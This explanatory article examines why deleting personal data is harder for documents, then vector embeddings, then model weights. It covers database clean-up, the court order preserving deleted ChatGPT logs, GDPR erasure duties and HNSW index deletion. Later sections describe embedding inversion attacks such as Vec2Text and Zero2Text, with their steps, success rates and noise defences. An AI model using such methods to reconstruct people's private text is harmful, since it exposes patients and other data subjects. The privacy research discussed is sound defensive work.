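# Why removing information gets harder as it moves from documents to embeddings to model weights

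## What it means to remove information from an AI system

Removing information from an AI system means changing the system so that an item it once held no longer affects what it stores or outputs. The item may be a patient's record, a copyrighted song, or knowledge that a developer considers too dangerous to share. Requests to remove personal data often have legal force. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges organisations, under certain conditions, to erase a person's data on request, and California's Consumer Privacy Act imposes a similar duty. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) point out in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* that neither law precisely defines deletion. Deletion is harder to define for an AI system than for a sheet of paper because the system rarely holds an item in one place or form.

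### One diagnosis in five forms

Suppose a doctor types a note recording that a patient, Elena Marsh, has epilepsy. At this point the diagnosis is a document, meaning readable text in a file or a database row. The database stores the row under Marsh's patient number, so a clerk can find it quickly and delete it without changing any other patient's row. However, backups hold further copies, and many programs use soft delete, which marks a record as deleted and hides it but leaves it in storage.

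The clinic then buys an AI assistant that answers staff questions about the notes. To search by meaning as well as exact wording, the assistant's software uses a model to turn each note into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A vector index stores the lists and finds those closest to the query's, so a search for "seizure disorder" finds Marsh's note even though it contains neither word. A person can't read "epilepsy" in the numbers, but a technique called inversion can often reconstruct much of the original text from them.

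After some weeks of use, the diagnosis has also spread to places where nobody deliberately put it. The software keeps a cache of copies and intermediate results so that it doesn't have to fetch or compute the same thing twice. Many assistants also keep a memory, made up largely of notes the model writes about earlier conversations. One of these notes may now read "Ms Marsh should not drive", which a search for the word "epilepsy" would miss. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how often information spreads this way. They planted 35 secrets in conversations and had a small language model write the memory. The model copied the exact secret into one of its own memory entries in 14 cases, and the secret's topic in 22.

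An adapter is different because it is part of a model. A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its weights are the numbers in that calculation, often billions of them, and training adjusts them to improve the predictions. Suppose the clinic wants letters drafted in its house style. It takes a ready-made model and trains it a little further on its notes, which is called fine-tuning. To save money, it leaves the original weights unchanged and puts all the changes into an adapter, a small set of extra weights in a separate file. Training on Marsh's note changed numbers throughout that file, so the clinic can delete the whole file but cannot delete only Marsh's information from it.

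Finally, suppose someone posts the note on a public web page, and a developer collects that page along with many others for pretraining, the first and largest training run of a new model. The note shifts the weights slightly, as every other page does, and the finished model contains no record of which page changed which weights. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of AI systems with lasting memory, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) write that a fact in the weights cannot be given a tombstone, the marker a database uses to show that a row is deleted. Whether weights contain personal data at all is a separate legal question. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous, according to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May.

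### Logical, physical and semantic deletion

"Delete" can mean at least three things, which *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. Logical deletion means that a record stops appearing in query results, even if its bytes remain in storage. Physical deletion means that the system overwrites the bytes or otherwise makes them unreadable. Semantic deletion means that no one can use what remains to infer more about the deleted data than they could if the system had never stored it.

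Their worked example is a company's staff table. Employee e5, whose pay band was B4, has asked the company to delete it.

| Employee | Team | Title | Level | Manager | City | Pay band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | Ads | Software engineer | L4 | m10 | New York | B4 |
| e2 | Ads | Software engineer | L4 | m10 | New York | B4 |
| e3 | Ads | Software engineer | L5 | m10 | New York | B5 |
| e4 | Infrastructure | Reliability engineer | L4 | m12 | Seattle | B4 |
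| e5 | Ads | Software engineer | L4 | m10 | New York | (deleted) |

In a PostgreSQL database, the company can remove the old row and insert a new one with the pay band left blank. This completes the logical deletion, since a query for e5's band now returns nothing. The old version of the row stays on disk until a clean-up process called VACUUM reclaims the space. Some other databases, such as Cassandra, first mark the data as deleted with a tombstone and drop it only when they later merge their files. In both cases, physical deletion is complete after the clean-up.

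Anyone who can see the table can still work out e5's band. The company pays people with the same title in the same team within a narrow range, and the other three software engineers in Ads are in B4, B4 and B5, which leaves B4 and B5 as candidates. The manager points to the same two bands, because m10 supervises people at levels L4 and L5, and those levels go with B4 and B5. All three of the other L4 employees are in B4, so e5 almost certainly was too. Chakraborty and colleagues call this the semantic gap, where a value has been deleted from storage but can still be inferred.

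Deleting more cells can make the missing pay band harder to infer. Blanking the level brings the two candidates back, and blanking team, title and manager as well removes the remaining ways to infer the band, but leaves only an employee number and a city in the row. The extra blanks can also reveal the band. Suppose that team and title predict pay only in bands B3 and above, and that the software blanks those two cells only where they would be predictive. Anyone who notices the blanks and knows this rule can then tell that the missing band was B3 or higher.

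A deleted value can therefore leak through the remaining data or through the pattern of the deletion, such as which cells went blank and how many. Garg and colleagues note that if a server stores files side by side, the gap left by a deleted file may reveal the file's size and owner. Deleting more data to prevent the first kind of leak may cause the second. Most of the mechanisms that Chakraborty and colleagues classified control only leaks from the remaining data, and tend to avoid a revealing pattern by deleting far more than the request covers. Their classification includes none that controls both. Deletion patterns can also reveal information in a model, which singles out a patient if it answers questions about every other patient.

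### The never-stored standard

A standard for deletion must specify how much an observer should be unable to infer, but it cannot require that nobody be able to guess the deleted item. Work on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the results of an analysis barely depend on any one person's data, shows why. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) tells a parable about Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. They rise whether or not her data were in the study, so withdrawing her data would not have helped her. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the example of a smoking study that ended in 1972 but supports guesses about people born afterwards, whose data it cannot have contained. According to *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024),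 a promise that nobody will learn anything about a person could be kept only by collecting or using no data.

*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) compares the belief an observer forms from the actual output with the belief the same observer would form if the person's record had been replaced with a default value. It requires the distance between the two beliefs to be at most a small number ε, whatever the observer believed beforehand. The same comparison can be used to judge a deletion. For example, an acquaintance who knows which drug Marsh takes might put her chance of having epilepsy at 60 per cent after looking through a clinic system that had never held the note. If the acquaintance still arrives at 60 per cent once the note is deleted, the deletion has succeeded, even though 60 per cent is a fairly good guess. It has failed if leftover summaries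 raise the estimate to 95 per cent.

Garg and colleagues formalise deletion itself as leaving no trace. They compare a real world, in which a user hands over data and later asks for its deletion, with an ideal world, in which the user never communicates with the operator. The deletion succeeds if the operator's memory and its communications with everyone else have the same, or very nearly the same, probability distribution in both worlds. To meet this demanding standard, the operator must also erase whatever it derived from the data. It must not have passed the data to outsiders before the request, because they would never have received it in the ideal world.

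Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, object that the requirement is too strict wherever people share data so that others will see it. A public bulletin board could never comply, because other users will have read Alice's post before she deletes it. Their alternative, deletion-as-control, requires the operator's records and later behaviour to stop depending on Alice's data, except through effects the data has already had on other people. If Bob has put up his own copy of her post, that copy may stay. The objection is surely right about bulletin boards, but it is much weaker for a clinic note, which nobody wrote for the public. In either case, the comparison with a system that never stored the data still applies to whatever the operator holds on its own account.

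*Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies* (Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2025) compares what can be inferred after a deletion with what could be inferred just before the item was stored. In its example, a database stores Alice's telephone area code, 949, and then her city, Irvine. The database accepts only the codes 714 and 949 for Irvine, so if Alice deletes her area code, the city still narrows it to two values. Nobody could have inferred that before the code was stored, so under the paper's rule the city must be deleted too. The never-stored standard instead compares the database with one that never received the area code. That database would still contain the city and support the same inference, so the city can stay. This standard is also more natural for a trained model, which can be compared with a second model trained from scratch without the item. Cohen and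 colleagues describe machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had not learned certain data, in roughly these terms.

### Four questions about any removal

An operator who wants to meet the never-stored standard must first be able to find the information. Garg and colleagues remark that a company can hardly delete a user's data if it does not know where the data is, so careful book-keeping is part of deletion. Ordinary records already cause trouble. The EDPB (2026) compiled privacy regulators' findings on how 764 organisations handle erasure requests, and the seven recurring problems included missing internal procedures and the use of ineffective anonymisation in place of deletion. In Marsh's case, a patient number leads straight to the database row, the memory entry about driving takes some investigation to find, and no index leads to her information in the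 weights.

The next question is whether the operator can remove the information without damaging the rest. The stripped staff record shows such damage on a small scale. Ameur and colleagues measured it for assistant memory, using their own design, which makes every entry unreadable if the model had the forgotten message in view when writing it. When the model summarised whole sessions, forgetting 1 per cent of the messages destroyed 73.0 per cent of the entries it had written. When it wrote from four messages at a time, the loss was 3.8 per cent. The damage thus depends heavily on how thoroughly the system had mixed its sources.

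An operator generally cannot prove that it has removed information, because a dishonest operator can always keep a secret copy, as Garg and colleagues explain. They mention exceptions under special assumptions, such as a known limit on the operator's storage. Even when the operator is honest, logs showing that a delete command ran or that a storage engine reclaimed the bytes do not certify that the value can no longer be inferred, as Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) stress. In practice, checking removal means inspecting the storage or probing the system, and a probe may find nothing because it was too weak.

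The last question is whether deletion can reach every copy. Ding and colleagues argue that it has to extend to summaries, embeddings and cached prompts. Of the 435 works they classified, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 66 with forgetting it. Ameur and colleagues list copies that no storage scheme can reach, including information already in the model's weights, information repeated in other sources, and information someone copied out before the deletion request. If Marsh's sister has mentioned the epilepsy in a message of her own, deleting the doctor's note does not delete her message.

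### Three kinds of observer

None of these questions can be answered without specifying who is looking for the information. The first case is a user who can only query the system. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted random codes in chat histories, deleted them in several ways, and then tried to recover them by querying the assistant. When the software deleted only the original messages, the codes were still recoverable from the assistant's own summaries in about 20 per cent of cases. Rewriting, dropping or redacting the summaries as well reduced this to zero. That result comes from 50 test histories and counts only answers that repeated a code exactly. The same test could miss a leaked diagnosis, which is much easier to paraphrase than a random code.

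Someone who can read the storage directly, such as a backup operator or a thief with a stolen laptop, doesn't need to get the system to reveal anything. Ameur and colleagues gave such an attacker every file and all the current encryption keys. After logical deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 forgotten secrets. Giving each item its own key and destroying the forgotten message's key still left 67 of them readable, mainly because the model had written the secrets into other entries. With the design that also locks those entries, the attacker recovered none.

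The attacker in that experiment did not examine the model's weights. A different kind of observer has the weights but needs no access to the clinic's storage. Anyone who downloads an openly released model is in this position, as are the developer's own engineers. They can run the model without the operator's filters, so a filter that blocks questions about Marsh may well stop a curious receptionist but won't stop them. They can also read the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and train it further to see whether supposedly removed knowledge returns.

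## Deleted ChatGPT conversations kept under a court order

A ChatGPT conversation is a document, the form in which information is easiest to find and delete. OpenAI stores it as text under the user's account. When a user deletes a conversation, it disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI's policy is to erase it from its systems within 30 days unless the company must keep it for legal or security reasons. From May to September 2025, a court order required OpenAI to keep conversations deleted by individual users everywhere.

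### The order and the people it covered

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that it had copied millions of the newspaper's articles. The Times and several other news organisations wanted to examine ChatGPT's output logs, the stored records of conversations, to see how often the models reproduced their work. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, and to store them separately. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, but Wang (2025), in *Order*, refused three days later, partly because deletions might distort the evidence. At a hearing in January she had described a hypothetical user who gets round the Times's paywall through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. Such copying would then look rarer in the remaining logs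 than it was.

In a brief of 23 May, OpenAI (2025) described this as speculation and noted that the newspapers themselves estimated that only 0.006 per cent of the data might be relevant. With about 60 billion records in question, that would still be about 3.6 million records. OpenAI's more serious objection was that its users had no part in the lawsuit and had chosen to delete text that might include their household budgets or drafts of their wedding vows.

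According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and to customers who reach the models through the company's programming interface (API). It did not cover API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stores their text and so had nothing to preserve. It also did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, the versions for large organisations and for universities. The court clarified on 27 May that Enterprise was exempt, though a judge could presumably have decided otherwise.

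For everyone else, logical deletion worked as before, and a deleted conversation still disappeared from the user's account. But OpenAI suspended the physical deletion due within 30 days, which users could not have seen from their screens. It kept the text in a separate store under a legal hold, which is an instruction to keep possible evidence, and gave access only to a small legal and security team.

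### What OpenAI still held afterwards

The two sides eventually agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations. That duty ended on 26 September, although the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) is dated 9 October. OpenAI still had to store the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, as Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. It also had to keep preserving the outputs of accounts that the parties had agreed on.

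OpenAI described the remaining data as limited user data from April to September 2025. The range starts before the order, probably because conversations deleted in mid-April were still within the 30-day wait before permanent deletion when the order arrived. OpenAI may therefore still have a conversation that someone in Ohio deleted in June 2025, but it should not have one that someone in Paris deleted that month.

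The newspapers also wanted to read a sample of the logs, and Wang ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million anonymised conversations, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). A district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes controls designed to stop the Times copying or printing conversations that don't bear directly on the case. Users can still delete these conversations from their accounts, but doing so is unlikely to remove the copies supplied as evidence.

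In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, in part because, they alleged, it had kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations in the 20 million sample, about 5 per cent, because the originals were missing. OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The copyright case was still awaiting a summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, when Rijo (2026) published *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* in November.

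The allegation is at least technically plausible. OpenAI had told the court in May 2025 that a hold on all conversations in all its products would take months of engineering and require rebuilding parts of its core data systems. An operator has to know where each copy is and which program will remove it, both to stop a deletion routine and to make sure a deletion is complete.

### From a deleted row to overwritten bytes

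Databases delete in stages even without a court order. Suppose the clinic wants to remove Elena Marsh's note. If its software uses soft delete, it hides her row by changing the value of one field, and no clean-up will remove the row until the software issues a real delete command. Operators often want this delay because people delete things by mistake. OpenAI's lawyers told the court in May 2026 that the company keeps material designated for deletion for 30 days so that it can go back to it.

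A real delete command doesn't erase the row either. PostgreSQL writes the deleting transaction's number into the row's header. Queries that start after the deletion skip the row, but queries already running can still read it, so a long report doesn't change halfway through. Once no running query could still read the old row, VACUUM can reclaim its space. By default, PostgreSQL starts VACUUM automatically when a table's dead rows exceed 50 plus a fifth of the table, or 200,050 for a million notes. A burst of new entries or a manual command can trigger it sooner, but a single deleted note may stay in the table for a long time.

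Chakraborty and colleagues treat this reclamation as the moment of physical deletion, but VACUUM usually just frees the space for reuse. Some of the old bytes can stay there until the database writes a new row over them. Until then, someone with the raw file might still be able to read the note.

Log-structured stores such as Cassandra never change a file once they have written it, so the tombstone for a deleted note goes into a newer file. The note itself disappears at compaction, when the database merges the files. Cassandra has to keep the tombstone for a while after the note is gone, because it normally stores copies of the data, called replicas, on several machines. A machine that was offline during the deletion still holds the note and has no tombstone. If the other machines had already discarded theirs, they would copy the note back as new data. Cassandra therefore keeps tombstones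 for ten days by default, and operators need to synchronise the machines within that time.

Some research systems, such as Lethe, set a deadline for removing the bytes, but Chakraborty and colleagues still consider removing them on time an open problem. They add that the clean-up can appear in logs and affect the system's speed, so an observer may learn that a deletion took place and roughly when.

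The note also exists outside the table. PostgreSQL records every change in a log before it alters the table's files, so that it can recover from a crash and keep its replicas up to date. The log entry for the original insertion contains the note. A clinic that archives these logs can rebuild its database as it stood at any moment before the deletion. Its nightly backups contain the note too. If the server fails and the staff restore last week's backup, they also restore Marsh's diagnosis.

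### Destroying the key instead of the text

With cryptographic erasure, the clinic doesn't have to track down every copy. It generates a separate key for each patient, encrypts Marsh's note with hers before storing it, and keeps the keys in another system. The database, replicas, logs and backups then all contain the same encrypted text. When Marsh asks for deletion, the clinic destroys her key, typically 32 bytes long, and every copy becomes unreadable at once, including those on backup tapes in a warehouse.

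The clinic must now delete every copy of the key, including those in backups. If it copies its key system every night, last night's copy still contains Marsh's key, and restoring the key and database backups brings back the note. Encrypting the patients' keys under a master key does not solve this, because anyone with the master key can decrypt the backup copy of Marsh's key. The clinic has to let its key backups expire quickly, or keep the keys in hardware they cannot be copied from. It also needs a separate key for each patient from the start, because deleting a single key for the whole database would make every patient's records unreadable.

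Destroying an encryption key doesn't affect readable text that has already reached an email, a search index or, as in the experiment by Ameur and colleagues, an assistant's other memory entries. Operators can also encrypt embeddings, but that makes them harder to search. The encrypted text stays in storage, so the deletion lasts only until someone breaks the encryption.

None of this would have let OpenAI honour its users' deletions in the summer of 2025, because destroying the key to a conversation covered by the court order would have destroyed evidence, just as overwriting the conversation would.

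### Article 17 and the 2026 study of erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR obliges an organisation to erase personal data "without undue delay" if any one of six grounds applies:

- The organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected or used them.
- The person has withdrawn consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person has successfully objected to the use of the data, or objects to direct marketing.
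- The organisation has used the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires erasure.
- The organisation collected the data from a child through an online service, on the basis of consent.

An organization may refuse an erasure request if it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, for a legal duty or public task under EU or national law, for public health, or for legal claims. It may also refuse if erasure would seriously impair archiving in the public interest, research or statistics.

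The May 2025 order does not fit these exceptions well. An American judge's order does not create a duty under EU or national law. The exception for legal claims comes closer, but it covers only data necessary for a claim, and it is hard to argue that a dispute over newspaper articles required keeping every conversation deleted in Europe. OpenAI said at the time that it had to comply while it challenged the order. The October agreement eased the conflict by releasing the European conversations from the order.

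Most organisations that fall short of Article 17 have no such excuse. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), adopted in February, pools the findings of 32 data protection authorities, which contacted 7,943 organisations and received 764 answers. Four of the authorities that contacted the most organisations had response rates of 14 per cent or less, possibly in part because organisations feared an investigation, so actual practice may well be worse than the answers suggest. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average. Most of the organisations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so many of their procedures, where they had any, were untested.

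Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organisations left backups out of erasure by default and gave no justification. Some waited for a new backup to overwrite the old one, for instance after a month. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup can be unwise, since backups are meant to preserve data intact in case of an incident such as a ransomware attack. An organisation that leaves a backup unedited should keep track of erasure requests and carry them out again on any system it restores. It is unsettled how long a deleted record may stay in a backup before the delay becomes "undue", and the EDPB lists this as a question for future guidance.

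Organisations also commonly anonymise data instead of deleting it, for example to keep their statistics. This can be legitimate, because data that no longer relates to an identifiable person falls outside the GDPR. But several authorities found that some organisations had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes. If the clinic turns Elena Marsh into "patient 4471" but keeps her date of birth, her village and her epilepsy, her neighbours will still recognise her. Some medium-sized organisations anonymised well, while some large ones used weak masking.

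The ChatGPT sample shows how hard it is to remove personal details from free text and keep the text useful. OpenAI first delivered the 20 million conversations with more than 19 billion redactions, close to a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result unusable, and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026.

### Which obstacles are technical

Engineering only partly explains why data survives the deletion of a document. Bytes remain after a delete command and archives are hard to edit, but shorter backup cycles and separate encryption keys largely solve both problems. Knowing where the copies are depends on management. Seventeen authorities in the EDPB's study found missing, incomplete or rarely reviewed procedures, and one organisation assumed that personal data in emails did not count. Some organisations treated closing a customer's account as erasure but kept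 the data in their internal systems. Deleted ChatGPT conversations were kept for a legal reason, and the retention ended when the parties reached an agreement.

Information is harder to find when it is stored under somebody else's name. OpenAI can find a conversation through the account it belongs to, but the newspapers wanted to search everyone's conversations for their own content. OpenAI told the court that it could run simple text searches on the last 30 days of conversations but had no feasible way to search the compressed archive. The newspapers dispute this and point to 78 million de-identified conversations that the company already had. Marsh would have the same problem if a neighbour had typed her diagnosis into ChatGPT. She could not tell OpenAI which account to search, and a copy without the neighbour's name would be even harder to trace.

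Once other people have copied a published document, no operator can recall it. When an organisation must erase personal data it has made public, the GDPR also requires it to take reasonable steps to tell others who use the data that the person wants links and copies removed. In *Proximus*, a 2022 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, a telephone subscriber had asked a Belgian directory publisher to stop listing their contact details. The publisher complied, but automatically published the details again after receiving an updated list from the subscriber's phone company. The court held that such a publisher must pass the request on to the company that supplied the data and to other directories, and that a regulator may require it to take reasonable steps to inform search engines.

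A publisher can pass on a removal request only to recipients it can identify. In its settlement with book authors, the AI developer Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, but this did not affect the copies that other people had taken from the same sites. If someone posts Marsh's note on a public web page and removes it a week later, an AI developer's crawler may already have saved the page, and the person who removed it cannot find out whether it did.

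## Deleted records in vector databases and the text recovered from them

When the clinic deletes Elena Marsh's note, it must also delete the note's embedding, a list of numbers that its assistant's search software computed from the text. The embedding is usually stored in a vector database, the program that manages the vector index. Operators often assume that embeddings reveal little, and some may store only embeddings to hold less personal data. This assumption matters most after a deletion, because a vector database can stop returning an embedding in search results but still have it on disk.

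### Guessing a text from its embedding

Inversion is a search for the text whose embedding comes closest to a given embedding. It has to be a search because nobody can run an embedding model backwards to turn 768 numbers into the sentence they came from. Anyone with access to the model can, however, embed a guessed sentence and compare the numbers. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in exactly the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. Under the definition in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), the recovered text need only approximate the original.

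Testing every possible text is hopeless. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>144</sup> different texts of 32 tokens. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, narrowed the search with a method named Vec2Text, which works in a loop:

1. A model that has learned from millions of texts and their embeddings guesses a text from the target embedding.
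2. The attacker runs the guess through the original embedding model and compares the result with the target.
3. Another model, the corrector, takes the guess, its embedding, the target and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a better guess.
4. The comparison and correction repeat, up to 50 times in the main experiments, and the software can keep several of the best candidates from each round.

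Two different texts rarely have the same embedding, so if a guess has a similarity of 1, the attacker can conclude that it is right. A thief could confirm the wording of Marsh's note this way without having seen it.

Vec2Text's first guess was never exactly right on 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an openly available model. After 50 rounds, it had recovered 92 per cent of the passages word for word, or 41 per cent if it kept only one candidate per round. With an OpenAI embedding model of the time, it recovered 61 per cent of web passages of about 32 tokens exactly, but only 8 per cent of passages of about 81 tokens.

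Morris and colleagues also tested the GTR-base version of Vec2Text on notes from an American intensive-care database, with invented patient names. They cut each note to 32 tokens and used only notes that contained a name. Vec2Text recovered 89 per cent of the full names and 26 per cent of the notes exactly, although its models were trained on Wikipedia. When it failed, it often came close, for example by turning "Arntson" into "Arpson".

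Newer commercial models are vulnerable to the same attack. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) retrained Vec2Text for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and for a Mistral model, which took about 60 hours per model on five graphics processors. They tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, roughly one short sentence, with at most five corrections and one candidate per round. For the OpenAI model, they recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related prompts, 24.5 per cent of general instructions and 14.4 per cent of Wikipedia passages, ignoring capitalisation. The health prompts were mostly things people might ask a chatbot, and many may begin with a stock phrase such as "What are the symptoms of". A doctor's shorthand is less predictable, so the 47.4 per cent is weak evidence of how many clinical notes could be recovered.

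### How much text fits in a vector

Inversion can work because an embedding has ample room for the exact wording of a short note. An embedding of 768 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, holds 768 × 32 = 24,576 bits. Picking one token out of about 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so specifying any text of 32 tokens takes 32 × 15 = 480 bits, or about 2 per cent of that space.

Some embedding models accept inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. Specifying an arbitrary text of that length takes about 123,000 bits, five times what the vector can hold. Because there are far more texts than vectors, many texts must share an embedding, and no attack can determine which of them was the original.

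Ordinary prose is much more predictable than a random string of tokens, so more of it fits in the same number of bits. Good language models predict everyday prose at about three bits per token, and at that rate 8,192 tokens would just fit into 24,576 bits. The count therefore rules out recovering long lists of random codes, but doesn't strictly rule out recovering a long letter. In practice, recovery fails at much shorter lengths. Vec2Text recovered just 8 per cent of the 81-token passages exactly, although each needed only about 1,200 bits. Embedding models learn to put similar texts close together and keep exact wording only as a by-product.

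This gives long documents little protection, because search software commonly splits them into passages before embedding them. Marsh's ten-page medical history would become dozens of vectors, each encoding a much shorter text.

### Attacks that need less data

Vec2Text needs millions of texts with their embeddings from the target's own model. Embedding 5 million short documents cost about $35 at the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues quote, but training takes days, and the result works less well on texts unlike its training data. ALGEN (2025) needs much less data from the target's model. It trains a text generator on general text, using an embedding model the attacker chooses, and then learns to translate the target's embeddings into that model's. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods of this kind typically use 1,000 to 8,000 leaked pairs of text and embedding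 to learn the translation.

Zero2Text needs no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings and no training. An ordinary language model generates possible continuations of a text, one token at a time. The attacker embeds them with a freely available model on their own computer, then uses a linear formula to translate those embeddings into the target model's. The attacker sends only some of the continuations to the target model, uses the embeddings it returns to improve the formula, and keeps the ten most promising texts before moving to the next token. Each text took an average of about 2,180 queries totaling 13,880 tokens, which would have cost about a seventh of a cent at the 2023 price.

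The reconstructions are rough. Kim and colleagues scored them with ROUGE-L, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how many words two texts share in the same order. On web passages embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, Zero2Text scored 0.26, ALGEN 0.15 and Vec2Text 0.09. Vec2Text had only 1,000 training pairs instead of its usual millions, so these scores only compare the attacks when the attacker has little data. In one example, Zero2Text recovered the name and purpose of BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation, but added that it was the most widely used protocol in the industry, which the original did not say. A similar reconstruction of a medical record could still harm the patient, because the name of the disease is the sensitive part, but it could also contain errors the attacker wouldn't notice.

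The simplest defence is to add random noise to each embedding before storing it. Morris and colleagues found a level of noise that cut Vec2Text's reconstruction score to 13 per cent of its original value while reducing search quality by about 2 per cent. They described this only as a defence against naive attacks, and later results support their caution. Kim and colleagues applied two kinds of noise designed for differential privacy to embeddings of medical abstracts. At the strongest setting, the Zero2Text attack's ROUGE-L score fell from 0.26 to about 0.14, compared with a baseline of 0.10 for purely random noise. The noise removed most, but not all, of the attack's gain over that baseline. The comparison leaves out search accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a clinic could still use an index with that much noise.

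### How a graph index links records

Comparing a query with every embedding is too slow in a vector database that holds ten million of them, so most vector databases search a graph instead. The most common type is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). Each embedding is a node linked to a limited number of others, often 32 or 64, most of them nearby. A search starts at a fixed entry point and repeatedly moves to the linked node closest to the query until no link leads closer. The upper layers have few nodes and long links, so the search can cross the collection in a few steps, and the bottom layer contains every node. The software also keeps a list of promising nodes so that the search doesn't stop too early.

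Every node is thus both a record and part of the route to other records. Suppose Marsh's note mentions both epilepsy and driving, and its node connects a group of epilepsy notes with a group of letters to the licensing authority. If the clinic removes the node, the assistant may no longer find the letters when its search starts among the epilepsy notes, even though they are still in the database.

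Repairing the gap is difficult because each node stores only its outgoing links, so the index has no record of which nodes pointed to Marsh's note. *MERIT* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two direct ways to find these incoming links. The database can store every link in both directions, which doubles that part of its records, or it can search for the incoming links at each deletion, which is slow. Two existing repair methods take shortcuts instead, and in the paper's tests on a collection of a million vectors, they found on average 42 and 66 per cent of the incoming links.

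*How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?* (Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui, 2025) compares the three basic ways of deleting vectors from an HNSW index. Marking, a form of soft delete, leaves the node in the graph but hides it from the results. Physical removal takes out the node and its links. Rebuilding constructs a new graph from the remaining vectors. The researchers kept 500,000 vectors in the index and repeatedly replaced 100,000 of them.

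| Method | Deleted vector | Time to delete 100,000 | Search after repeated updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | Stays in the index | About 0.0001 seconds | Slowest and least accurate |
| Physical removal | Leaves the index | Up to about 100 seconds | Fastest, slightly less accurate than rebuilding |
| Rebuilding | Absent from the new index | About 100 seconds or more | Most accurate |

Rebuilding is especially wasteful for small deletions. Removing 1,000 vectors takes about as long as removing 100,000, because the software has to construct the whole graph either way. A clinic that rebuilt its index for every erasure request would repeat all of that work each time to remove one patient's data.

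Marking can also be accurate. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) reports an experiment that deleted 80 per cent of a million vectors, in which marking gave more accurate searches than any other method tested, including regular rebuilding. But marking needed about three times as many distance calculations as the paper's proposed repair method, and it never freed any memory. The results apparently differ because the software treats marked nodes differently. Yamashita and colleagues' version finishes the search and then removes the deleted records, so a list of ten results may shrink to six. The other version lets the search pass through marked nodes and continue.

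Marking a vector as deleted therefore suits operators who care about speed and accuracy, but the vector stays on disk until a later clean-up, whose timing depends on the product. Weaviate's default has been to start a background clean-up every five minutes. The pgvector extension keeps its index inside PostgreSQL and relies on VACUUM. Qdrant's default has been to rewrite a block of storage once a fifth of its vectors are marked as deleted, so a small clinic that deletes one note may stay below the threshold indefinitely. As with documents, a finished clean-up may free the space without overwriting the old bytes, and it doesn't remove the vector from backups.

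The MERIT method can delete a vector immediately, in about the time it takes to insert one. It repairs the links it can find with little computation and gives every storage slot a version number. When the database empties a slot, it raises the number, and searches ignore any link that carries the old one. Those outdated links remain in storage until the database next rewrites the lists that contain them. Until then, someone who reads the raw index could find the nodes that still point to the empty slot and infer roughly what the deleted record was about, since linked nodes are usually similar.

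### The Ghost Vectors experiment

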